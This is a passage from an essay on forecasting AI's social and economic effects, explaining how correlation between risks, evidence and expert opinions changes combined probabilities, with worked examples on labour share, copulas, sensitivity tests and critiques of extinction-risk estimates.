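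Mixing the answers nearly halves the simple average but changes the geometric mean by far fewer percentage points. This is because multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on which answers go together. If everyone had answered every question, the geometric mean of the *probabilities* would be the same with or without mixing. Odds are almost the same as probabilities when both are small, so the geometric mean of odds changes only modestly. The objection about correlation is therefore a serious problem for the 9.6%, but it explains little of the gap between the Future Fund's 15% and Bates's 1.6%, which comes mostly from his choice of average.

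The geometric mean gives great weight to very low forecasts, so for the two imaginary respondents above it is 0.4%. But if the forecaster thinks one of them is right and has no idea which, the probability of a catastrophe is 47%, because she has a 50% chance of being in the dangerous world. Bates thought there was a plausible case for either average and only weakly preferred the geometric one. He wanted readers to look at the whole distribution.

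His result also depended on a model in which every step must happen. One critic predicted that applying the same procedure to a list of separate routes to catastrophe would produce a much higher but equally misleading risk estimate.

### Averages of products

The gap between 17.3% and 9.6% is an instance of a general rule about averages. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, which is why 1.39 was the correct average number of bad outcomes. The average of a product needs an extra term:

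average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

The *covariance* is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means. It is positive if X and Y tend to be high at the same time, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. The formula can be derived by writing each variable as its mean plus a deviation, multiplying out, and taking the average. Terms with only one deviation average to zero, which leaves the product of the means plus the covariance.

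Here is an example with invented numbers. After a fast takeoff, which has a 30% probability, AI displaces 40 million workers and they wait 12 months for benefits because agencies can't cope. Otherwise it displaces 10 million, who wait two months. On average, 19 million workers lose their jobs and the wait is five months. Multiplying the averages gives 95 million worker-months without support. But the true average is

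0.3 × (40 × 12) + 0.7 × (10 × 2) = 158 million

The missing 63 million is the covariance between job losses and delays. A forecaster who estimated each correctly but separately would still miss two fifths of the expected hardship, because delays are longest when the most people need help.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the value humanity could achieve, because a single serious flaw can spoil an otherwise wonderful world. For instance, everyone might be happy and free but nearly identical. To represent this, the paper suggests treating the value of the future as the product of several "relatively independent" factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity.

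In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Even a future at the 99.9th percentile, which counts as the best feasible one in the model, has a value of only 0.48.

Much of this gloomy result comes from assuming that the factors are independent. If the five factors were always equal to one another, each could still take any value between 0 and 1, but the average value of the future would be 1/6, or about 0.17. The value of the best feasible future would also rise, to nearly 1, so the average would go from about 7% to 17% of the best feasible value.

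Partial dependence has a large effect too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a society is good at reflecting on its mistakes and correcting them. If it is, every factor falls somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If it isn't, every factor falls between 0 and 0.5. Each factor on its own behaves exactly as before, and any two have a correlation of 0.75. The average value is now

0.5 × 0.75⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ = 0.12

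which is almost four times the toy model's figure.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the same series, gives a reason to expect a common cause of this kind. It argues that a narrow target doesn't by itself make good futures very unlikely, because people may aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, a society that deliberately tried to get things right might do well on many factors at once.

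Some of the factors also affect one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future with a person's wellbeing, which depends on factors such as health, relationships and material comfort. But illness can lead someone to lose a job and can strain a marriage, so these factors aren't independent. The links between income, institutions and meaning suggest that the corresponding features of a society also covary positively.

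Other factors may compete for the same limited resource. If autonomy and safety do, so that one is X and the other is 1 − X, their average product is 1/6 instead of the 1/4 that independence implies, and the toy model would be too optimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for their conclusion from how different moral theories value resources, and that argument doesn't depend on the factors being independent.

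The number of factors matters as much as their dependence. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only about 10⁻²⁰ as much as a near-best one. If the factors are independent, like those in the toy model, 67 are enough to bring the average below that level. This is the multiple-stage problem again. Splitting happiness into physical and mental happiness and treating the two as independent would halve the estimated value of the future, even though the future itself would be the same.

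The same post objects that the toy model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one that spreads animal suffering across the universe. Letting factors go below zero wouldn't fix this, because two negative factors have a positive product, so a world that was terrible in two ways would count as good.

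## Double-counting when evidence and expert opinions are combined

Multiplying can also mislead a forecaster who updates on evidence. Suppose that in 2040 an observer in the running example can't tell whether takeoff was fast, because AI laboratories keep their results secret. She knows that income is concentrated, institutions are failing and people have lost their sense of meaning. To update the odds of a fast takeoff, she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of this evidence.

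The example's invented tables give a ratio for each observation on its own:

| Observation | Probability if takeoff was fast | Probability if it wasn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated income | 70% | 30% | 2.33 |
| Failing institutions | 61% | 29% | 2.10 |
| Loss of meaning | 41.1% | 23.3% | 1.76 |

Her starting odds are 3 to 7, or 30%. If she multiplies them by all three ratios, she gets 3.7 to 1, or 79%. The correct answer is 58%. To reach it, she has to work out each ratio on the assumption that the earlier observations are already known:

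- Concentrated income has a ratio of 70/30, or 2.33, which takes her from 30% to 50%.
- When income is concentrated, institutions fail with a probability of 70% after a fast takeoff and 50% otherwise. The ratio is 1.4, which takes her to 58%.
- When income is concentrated *and* institutions fail, the probability of a loss of meaning is 60% whether or not takeoff was fast. The ratio is 1, so she stays at 58%.

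Failing institutions are weaker evidence about speed here than in the table because concentrated income makes them likely at any speed, and she has already counted the income. Loss of meaning adds no further evidence because the example has no direct arrow from speed to meaning. If the example included the direct effect considered earlier, which gave probabilities of about 64% and 54%, the last ratio would be 1.18 and her answer would be 62%.

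Whether a piece of evidence is redundant depends on what else she knows. The total is the same in any order, but if she had heard about the loss of meaning first, it would have counted for the full 1.76, and the other two observations together would have counted for only 1.85.

### When the ratios can be multiplied

She can multiply the separate ratios if the observations are conditionally independent both when takeoff is fast and when it isn't. The observations can still be correlated overall, and two good signs of a fast takeoff always will be, because both tend to appear when takeoff is fast. In the common-cause example at the start, concentrated income and failing institutions each had a probability of 65% after a fast takeoff and 15% otherwise, and had no other connection. Each has a ratio of 4.33, and multiplying them correctly raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 89%.

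Forecasters sometimes assume conditional independence because modeling the dependence is too complicated. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators to judge whether AI systems are conscious, makes this assumption but calls it unrealistic. Treating related indicators as independent is like Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The model reduces this double-counting by grouping related indicators under a shared feature, so they can affect the conclusion only through that feature.

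The same arrangement would help with AI forecasts. Suppose the observer has ten statistics that all suggest income is concentrated and that bear on takeoff speed only through income. Even if they make her certain that income is concentrated, they can't multiply the odds of a fast takeoff by more than 2.33, so her probability can't go above 50%. If she instead multiplied those odds by just 1.5 for each statistic, she would reach 96%.

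### A test for lists of arguments

An article about AI may give many reasons for pessimism without any likelihood ratios. The reader can still identify the cause that the arguments share, then ask what each argument adds if that cause has happened and what it adds if it hasn't.

Here are five common reasons to expect AI to go badly for most people. All of them start from a falling labour share.

| Reason for pessimism | What else must be true once the labour share has fallen |
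|---|---|
| The gains will go to a rich minority | Ownership of capital stays concentrated |
| Consumers won't be able to buy what AI produces | Owners don't spend or invest enough of their extra income, and governments don't fill the gap |
| Governments won't be able to afford benefits | They can't or won't collect more from profits |
| Citizens will lose political influence | Governments stop needing workers, and elections don't make up for it |
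| People will lose their sense of meaning | Jobs disappear as well as pay, and nothing replaces them |

The second column lists what each argument adds. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which develops the argument about consumers, considers a case in which AI displaces mid-career professionals, who have the largest mortgages and spend the most. This specifies which workers lose income, so it adds something even for a reader who already expects the labour share to fall. On benefits, *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that broad gains depend partly on how much capital income the public can capture.

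The third and fourth reasons might even make each other less likely. A government that taxes AI profits heavily can afford benefits, but it then depends less on taxing its workers' wages, which is how rentier states come to neglect their citizens. Someone who expects both problems needs to explain why a government too weak to tax profits would stop needing taxes on wages.

The probability of a large fall in the labour share also limits the combined probability of the five problems. Suppose that the fall has a probability of 42%, as in the running example, that none of the problems can happen without it, and that each has a 50% chance if the fall occurs. Each problem then has an overall probability of 21%. Treating them as independent gives a 69% chance of at least one, which is impossible because the fall they all require has only a 42% chance. If they are independent once the labour share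 has fallen, the correct figure is 41%. A sixth problem of the same kind would add less than one percentage point.

Some of these problems could happen without the fall. AI companies could gain political influence by lobbying, and people could lose their sense of purpose because AI outperforms them at work they still do. Those versions belong on the list as separate arguments.

The five predicted consequences of a fall in the labour share, however alarming, are not reasons to expect that fall. The observer in 2040 could treat failing institutions as evidence because she had seen them fail, but a reader today has seen only predictions of what would happen if the labour share fell.

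### How many opinions a panel is worth

Experts can repeat one another's information too. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, such as the labour share in 2040. Their estimates are right on average, their errors all have the same variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average:

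σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* experts with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five experts with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.5 independent experts (5/3.4). *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that, in general, dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. It noted that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low", as the table shows.

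| Experts | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The last row is the limit, 1/*r*. Each expert's error can be modeled as the sum of a part that all the experts share and a part of her own, with *r*, the correlation, being the shared part's fraction of the variance. There is a limit because averaging more experts cancels out their individual errors but not the shared error. At a correlation of 0.6, the 69 economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

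The formula can also combine probabilities. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit of 1/*r* for experts whose forecasts, expressed as log odds, have bell-shaped errors. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 30%, and each of five experts' opinions alone would double her odds. If the experts were independent, her odds would rise by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and her probability would rise to 93%. With a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 2 to the power of 1.47, or about 2.8, and her probability should rise only to 54%.

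Correlations this high are common. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between forecasts, not between errors. Accurate experts will agree closely because they all track the truth, so putting these figures into the formula could make a good panel look worse than it is.

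A low correlation between experts' judgements isn't always a good sign. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree more when they use the same information and weight it similarly, and less when their judgements are noisy. For example, an expert who guesses at random is uncorrelated with the others but adds no information.

The most useful additions to a panel are competent people with different information. Five equally accurate economists whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.47 independent experts, and adding a sixth raises that only to 1.5. Adding an equally accurate political scientist whose errors are unrelated to theirs would instead raise it to 2.47, provided the forecaster gives the political scientist about 40% of the weight. A simple average of all six would be equivalent to only 2, because the economists would still have five sixths of the weight.

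Asking several AI systems for a forecast raises the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models classify 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among those from the same developer, so choosing only the best models doesn't make them more independent. Someone who forms an opinion by reading about AI and then asks a chatbot trained on the same articles should expect it to share some of her errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who overlooks this overlap and mistakes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation.

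Nobody can measure *r* directly for takeoff, because there is no record of past takeoffs to compare forecasts with. Even with a record, the task would be hard. According to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022), the number of past cases needed to learn the best way to combine experts can grow exponentially with the number of experts if their information can be correlated in any way. Far fewer cases are enough if their information is conditionally independent. A forecaster of takeoff therefore has to estimate *r* from what the experts read, which methods they use and whom they talk to.

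### Experiments on correlation neglect

People often miss this kind of overlap even when someone explains it to them. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C and A with D. The second group could use A's estimate to work out the other three, so both groups had the same information.

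In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those gives a higher answer, 9.88, because computer A's estimate of 12 is part of every number. The median answer was 9.1 in this group and 8 in the group that saw the original estimates.

In nine of the ten such tasks that participants completed, the two groups' answers differed significantly, in the direction expected from double-counting. The error cost participants in the second group about €2.70 each, almost half the average payment for accuracy. On a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median participant scored 0.68, but most people scored close to 0 or 1.

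Tripling the payment for accuracy barely changed the median, which was 0.65 in Enke and Zimmermann's high-stakes version. Simplifying the problem to two computers and one average lowered the median to 0. It was also almost 0 when the same people saw both versions of the full problem, which drew their attention to the difference. The participants evidently could do the arithmetic, but many didn't notice that they needed to. This suggests that a forecaster should write down the original source of each claim before weighing any of them.

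The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The median was only 0.24 when participants could read the instructions at their own pace. But the experimenters told everyone exactly how the numbers overlapped and tested them on it before they began, which is more help than readers of AI forecasts usually get.

Double-counting made the participants follow computer A too closely, whether A was too high or too low, but it didn't make their estimates too high or too low on average. Someone who double-counts AI forecasts will likewise lean too far toward the shared source, whether it is gloomy or hopeful. She may also find it hard to learn from experience, because the wrong method sometimes gives the better answer, as it did in the task above, where the true number was 10.

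### Shared sources in AI economics

The formula that Acemoglu shares with Aghion and Bunel multiplies four inputs to estimate AI's effect on productivity. The MIT Stone Center sets their values side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
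| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

If the two papers had agreed, their agreement would not have supported the formula, because both assumed it. If the formula leaves out something important, both estimates are wrong for the same reason.

Some of the inputs also have a common origin. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) explains that the 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how exposed different tasks are to AI. The 27% is the average result of two studies, one of call-centre workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and an online experiment with white-collar tasks by Noy and Zhang. A later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), keeps the exposure figure of 19.9% but uses a productivity effect of 175.1%, projected from experiments with newer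 models. It multiplies these by a labour share of 57% and leaves out Acemoglu's factor for which tasks are worth automating, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years, about thirty times his estimate. But if the true exposure is twice as high as Eloundou and colleagues estimated, both estimates should double.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) says that exposure indices like this one have become standard tools, so the problem extends beyond a few papers. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* also draws on Eloundou and colleagues to set the share of tasks AI could eventually automate. A forecaster might cite that paper as evidence of weak demand, and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios as evidence of a falling labour share, without realising that both rely on the same ratings.

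In those scenarios, Korinek and colleagues set the share of tasks that AI can affect at values spanning the range that Eloundou and colleagues considered feasible. They based their starting value for the productivity gain partly on the call-centre study. They say that the scenarios "broadly correspond to the wide range of published predictions". The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate and to forecasts by banks and consultancies. They compare the extreme scenario with work on much more powerful AI, including two of Korinek's own earlier papers.

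The modest scenario's productivity gain of 0.7% over six years adds little support to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten. The two estimates use similar formulas, the same source for exposure and the same study of productivity, and Acemoglu commented on a draft of the later paper. The range from the modest to the extreme scenario reflects the range of earlier predictions, so it isn't independent evidence about how uncertain the future is either.

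The paper does contain some new evidence. Its starting values for 2026 draw on records of how people used Claude and on Census Bureau figures for how many firms used AI. Both date from late 2025, so Acemoglu's 2024 paper could not have used them. A forecaster who dismissed the whole paper as a repetition of older work would lose this information.

### Discarding too much

Discarding evidence because it overlaps with other evidence can cause as large an error as counting it twice. If the observer in the running example ignored the institutional failure because concentrated income helps to cause it, she would stop at 50% instead of 58%. In Enke and Zimmermann's task, a participant who dismissed the three averages as copies of computer A would answer 12, which is twice as far from the rational answer of 7.75 as the 9.88 she would get by ignoring the overlap.

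Averaging can also waste information. Suppose a forecaster gives fast takeoff a 30% chance, and two experts who began with the same opinion now both say 56%. If both experts have read the same company announcement, their average of 56% is right. But if one has read the announcement and the other has separate evidence of equal strength, the forecaster should count both pieces of evidence, which gives 79%. The experts' forecasts are identical in the two cases, so she has to ask them why they changed their minds.

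*Partial Information Framework* (2015) tested a method that allows for forecasters having separate information. Methods that treat forecasts as noisy versions of a single estimate stopped improving at about 30 forecasters, while the new method kept improving with more. It beat one of the older methods by 17% to 21% when some of the uncertainty about the events had been resolved, but by only about 2% when the events were still very uncertain, probably because the forecasters had little useful private information. Forecasts of takeoff speed seem closer to the very uncertain case. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about moving a combined forecast beyond the average unless she can identify the separate information.

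Dependence can also make evidence stronger. If two experts' errors have a correlation of −0.5, because one tends to be too high when the other is too low, the formula gives 2/0.5 = 4, so the pair is as informative as four independent experts. An economist who overestimates how quickly firms adopt new technology and one who underestimates it could form such a pair, if both made larger errors for the same industries.

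Some observations that are weak evidence separately are strong evidence together. Rapid economic growth could be an ordinary boom, and falling employment could be an ordinary recession, but ordinary booms create jobs, so neither explanation accounts for both observations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each observation has a probability of 50% after a fast takeoff and 25% otherwise, while the probability of seeing both is 40% after a fast takeoff and 2% otherwise. Each observation has a likelihood ratio of 2, so multiplying the two ratios gives 4, which raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 63%. The correct ratio for the combination is 40/2, or 20, which raises it from 30% to 90%.

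## Testing a forecast when the strength of dependence is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know how strongly two events depend on each other can still set limits on the probability that both happen. If the events have probabilities *a* and *b*, that probability is at least max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and at most min(*a*, *b*).

The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only if the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which forces the events to overlap. In the running example, with its invented numbers, there is a 70% chance that takeoff is not fast and a 61.4% chance that institutions cope. The probability of both is therefore at least 31.4%, however the two are related.

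The probability that all of *n* events happen is at least the sum of their individual probabilities minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest individual probability. The probability that at least one happens is at least the largest individual probability and at most the sum, up to 100%. The four risks in the running example have probabilities of 30%, 42%, 38.6% and 28.6%, so the probability that all four happen is between 0% and 28.6%, and the probability that at least one happens is between 42% and 100%.

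These ranges are wide, but the forecaster can narrow them by adding only the assumptions she trusts:

| What she assumes besides the four probabilities | All four | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–28.6% | 42–100% |
| Bad outcomes never make other bad outcomes less likely | 1.4–28.6% | 42–82.2% |
| Income is concentrated in 70% of fast takeoffs | 0–21% | 51–100% |
| The network's full tables for takeoff, income and institutions | 0–14.7% | 60.8–89.4% |

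In the second row, one end of each range is the figure for independence. For someone who is sure that the links are positive but doesn't know how strong they are, 1.4% is therefore the lowest possible figure for "all four", not a central estimate. The gap is proportionally larger for rare events. If two events each have a probability of 1%, the probability that both happen is 0.01% if they are independent, but the upper limit is 1%, a hundred times as high.

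### Copulas for quantities on a scale

A forecaster can use a copula to forecast the fall in the labour share together with the proportion of deadlines that agencies miss. *Coping with Copulas* (Schmidt, 2006) explains Abe Sklar's 1959 theorem, which underlies this method. Any joint distribution can be split into a separate distribution for each variable and a copula, and any copula can be combined with any separate distributions to make a valid joint distribution.

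The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from the bell-shaped normal distribution. Here is how it works with invented figures:

1. **Choose each distribution.** The forecaster expects the labour share to fall by 8.8 points, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of six points. For missed deadlines, her 10th percentile is 17%, her median 43% and her 90th percentile 73%. She chose both distributions to match the running example, so the labour share has a 42% chance of falling by at least ten points, and agencies have a 38.6% chance of missing more than half of their deadlines.
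2. **Choose the dependence.** She settles on a correlation of 0.5, perhaps after questioning experts.
3. **Sample.** A computer draws two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, say 1 and 0.5. It keeps the first and replaces the second with 0.5 × 1 + √(1 − 0.5²) × 0.5 = 0.93, which gives the pair the right correlation. These numbers are at the 84th and 82nd percentiles of the normal distribution. The computer then looks up the same percentiles in the forecaster's own distributions and finds a fall of 14.8 points and 66% of deadlines missed.
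4. **Read off the joint outcomes.** After many thousands of draws, she counts how often both thresholds are crossed.

Both are crossed in about 24% of draws. The causal network gave 25.2% for the same combination, and independence would give 16.2%.

She can also ask how likely it is that both quantities are in their worst tenth, with the labour share falling by at least 16.5 points and agencies missing at least 73% of their deadlines. The probability is 3.2% if the correlation is 0.5, compared with 1% if the two are independent.

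### Why one correlation doesn't settle the extremes

The 3.2% depends on the choice of a Gaussian copula as well as on the correlation. A *t copula* starts with the same pair of correlated normal numbers but divides both by a single random number before converting them to percentiles. When that number is small, both results become more extreme. This might represent a period of general turmoil, in which every forecast is more likely to miss by a wide margin. Lowering a setting called the degrees of freedom makes these joint extremes more common.

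The Gumbel copula treats the two ends of the scale differently. If high values are bad, it makes the worst outcomes coincide more often than the best ones. This table compares the copulas, with four degrees of freedom for the t copula and the Gumbel copula's setting (θ = 1.5) chosen to match the others near the middle:

| | Both above their medians | Both in their worst tenth | Both in their worst hundredth |
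|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Gaussian | 33% | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| t | 33% | 3.8% | 0.29% |
| Gumbel | 33% | 4.6% | 0.42% |

With all three copulas, both quantities are above their medians one time in three. But both are in their worst 1% more than twice as often with the t copula as with the Gaussian, and more than three times as often with the Gumbel.

The copulas differ more at greater extremes. Suppose one quantity turns out to be extremely bad, and the forecaster asks how likely the other is to be equally extreme. Schmidt explains that under a Gaussian copula, this probability approaches zero as the threshold becomes more severe, for any correlation below 1. With these settings, his formulas give limits of about 25% for the t copula and 41% for the Gumbel. Financial firms used Gaussian copulas in the 2000s to price bundles of loans, and some critics partly blame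 that practice for the 2008 financial crisis, when many loans went bad together.

Forecasters don't have enough data to tell which copula is right. In a thousand observations, the Gaussian copula predicts about one case in which both quantities are in their worst hundredth, and the t copula predicts about three, but there are no records of a thousand comparable transitions to advanced AI. Experts also can't distinguish 3.2% from 3.8% by introspection. A forecaster who cares about joint disasters should therefore run her model with at least two copulas and report all the results.

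*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) calls correlation a natural measure for bell-shaped and similar distributions, but it has other weaknesses outside that family. For example, if a variable is distributed symmetrically around zero, its correlation with its own square is zero, even though the variable completely determines the square. Similarly, a correlation near zero could hide the link between AI's speed and government action.

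Correlation can understate the dependence between skewed quantities. Schmidt gives an example with two log-normal variables, which have a long tail of high values, as household wealth does. Even if one always falls when the other rises, their correlation can be no lower than −0.37 in one case he works out, and −0.02 in a more skewed one. A forecaster who saw the second figure might wrongly conclude that the variables were almost unrelated.

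*Rank correlation* avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the values. One version, Kendall's tau, is the probability that, of two randomly drawn futures, the one with more inequality also has worse institutions, minus the probability that it has better ones. Tau is one third for all three copulas in the table, so the more unequal future has worse institutions in two thirds of pairs. The forecaster still has to choose a copula, because rank correlation doesn't determine how often extreme values occur together either.

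### When dependence matters

None of this affects the average of a sum. Suppose a government expects to spend $200 billion a year on income support and $200 billion on retraining after AI displaces workers. The expected total is $400 billion, however the two costs are related. But the spread of the total does depend on how they are related:

variance of (X + Y) = variance of X + variance of Y + 2 × covariance of X and Y

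The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If each cost has a standard deviation of $100 billion and their joint distribution is bell-shaped, the results are:

| Correlation | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the total exceeds $600 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $400 billion | $100 billion | 2% |
| 0 | $400 billion | $141 billion | 8% |
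| 0.5 | $400 billion | $173 billion | 12% |
| 1 | $400 billion | $200 billion | 16% |

A finance ministry can ignore the correlation when estimating the average cost, but not when deciding how large a reserve to hold.

Positive dependence can make a total less likely to exceed a threshold. The chance that the total exceeds $300 billion, which is below the average, falls from 76% to 69% as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Positive dependence also makes the difference between two quantities less uncertain, because the covariance is subtracted instead of added when calculating the variance. For example, if rapid AI progress raises both benefit payments and tax revenue from AI profits, the budget balance is less uncertain than it would be if the two were independent.

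The same formula applies to the number of bad outcomes in the running example. The average is 1.39 with or without dependence, but the variance is 0.90 if the outcomes are independent and 1.78 in the network, so the links between the variables almost double it.

### Testing the running example

Sarma and colleagues recommend transparent sensitivity analyses for influential AI forecasts. For a causal network, a simple version is to remove one arrow at a time and see what changes. The forecaster removes an arrow by replacing the probabilities it distinguishes with their weighted average, not by setting a probability to zero. To remove the arrow from takeoff to income, for example, she replaces the 70% chance of concentrated income after a fast takeoff and the 30% chance otherwise with 42% in both cases. The overall probability of concentrated income stays the same, so the test changes the dependence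 and almost nothing else.

The table's last column shows how much the probability of a loss of meaning after a fast takeoff would fall if a policy guaranteed that institutions coped.

| Arrow removed | All four | At least one | Loss of meaning after a fast takeoff | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 64.7% | 41.1% | −17 points |
| Takeoff to income | 5.3% | 70.8% | 31.9% | −13 points |
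| Takeoff to institutions | 7.6% | 66.1% | 38.0% | −14 points |
| Income to institutions | 7.7% | 68.7% | 40.5% | −16 points |
| Income to meaning | 7.3% | 66.9% | 36.3% | −21 points |
| Institutions to meaning | 7.1% | 66.5% | 38.0% | 0 |
| All five | 1.4% | 82.2% | 28.6% | 0 |

Some conclusions hold no matter which single arrow is removed. At least one bad outcome is still more likely than not, and the worst case is still more than three times as likely as under independence.

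Other conclusions each depend on one link. Without the arrow from takeoff to income, a fast takeoff raises the probability of a loss of meaning only about three percentage points above its average, compared with 12 in the full network. The policy's whole effect on meaning depends on the arrow from institutions to meaning, which has the weakest evidence of any link. Someone who wants to justify the policy by that effect should investigate this link before refining any other number.

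Removing an arrow is a crude test, so the forecaster should also vary its strength. In the network, the probability of a loss of meaning after a fast takeoff is

18% + 0.33 × P(concentrated income given fast takeoff)

This lets a forecaster work backwards from a decision. Suppose a government would pay for preparations if this probability were above one in three. The formula gives more than one in three whenever the probability of concentrated income after a fast takeoff is above about 46%. The figure assumed in the network is 70%, but the rough estimate from the economists' survey was 31%. The forecaster needs to decide only whether the probability is above or below 46%, not its exact value.

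Testing the links separately can be falsely reassuring, because someone who overestimates one link may overestimate them all. Averaging each of the network's 16 probabilities with its value under independence is a quick way to weaken every link at once. The four overall probabilities don't change, but the probability of "all four" falls to 5.1%, that of "at least one" rises to 73.5%, and that of a loss of meaning after a fast takeoff falls to 34.9%.

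She should also compare these changes with the effect of her other uncertainties. If the probability of a fast takeoff is 10% instead of 30%, and the rest of the network stays the same, the probability of the worst case is 2.9%. If it is 50%, the worst case rises to 14.7%. That range is wider than the one from removing any single arrow, so working on the arrows while treating 30% as settled would be a poor use of her time.

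### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Sensitivity tests start from numbers that someone has to supply. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers for the risk of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts. Extinction by AI has no comparable past events and no equivalent theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

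A good track record doesn't show whose judgement of rare risks to trust, because almost no amount of ordinary forecasting would reveal a tendency to exaggerate them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Being 95% confident that the more accurate one would score better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Averaging many forecasters doesn't help if they share the bias.

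They also argue, on political grounds, that a state should be able to justify its restrictions to the people they burden, and that an unexplained number doesn't do this.

The objection applies only partly to the running example. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and the labour share is an economic statistic that the government publishes regularly, so forecasters can build up a record on it. Dependence is harder to check. A forecast of concentrated income *given* a fast takeoff can be scored only if takeoff is fast, and only one of the 16 combinations will occur in 2040, so estimates of joint extremes have almost the same weakness as estimates of extinction.

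Not knowing how strongly the variables depend on each other is no reason to assume they are independent. Independence is also a claim about how they are related, and usually a less plausible one. A forecaster who thinks nobody can estimate the links should report the lowest and highest possible probabilities, such as 0 to 28.6% for all four bad outcomes happening together.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and still do some good if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A sensitivity test can check both conditions if people agree on the range to test. It can't settle who should bear the burden of proof, which Narayanan and Kapoor place on those who want to restrict AI development.

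### Stating ignorance separately

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts much of this criticism but would rather add numbers than drop them. He argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. The *Belief* that it will land on a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The *Plausibility* is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might also have stars. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the proportion of stars among the visible sides.

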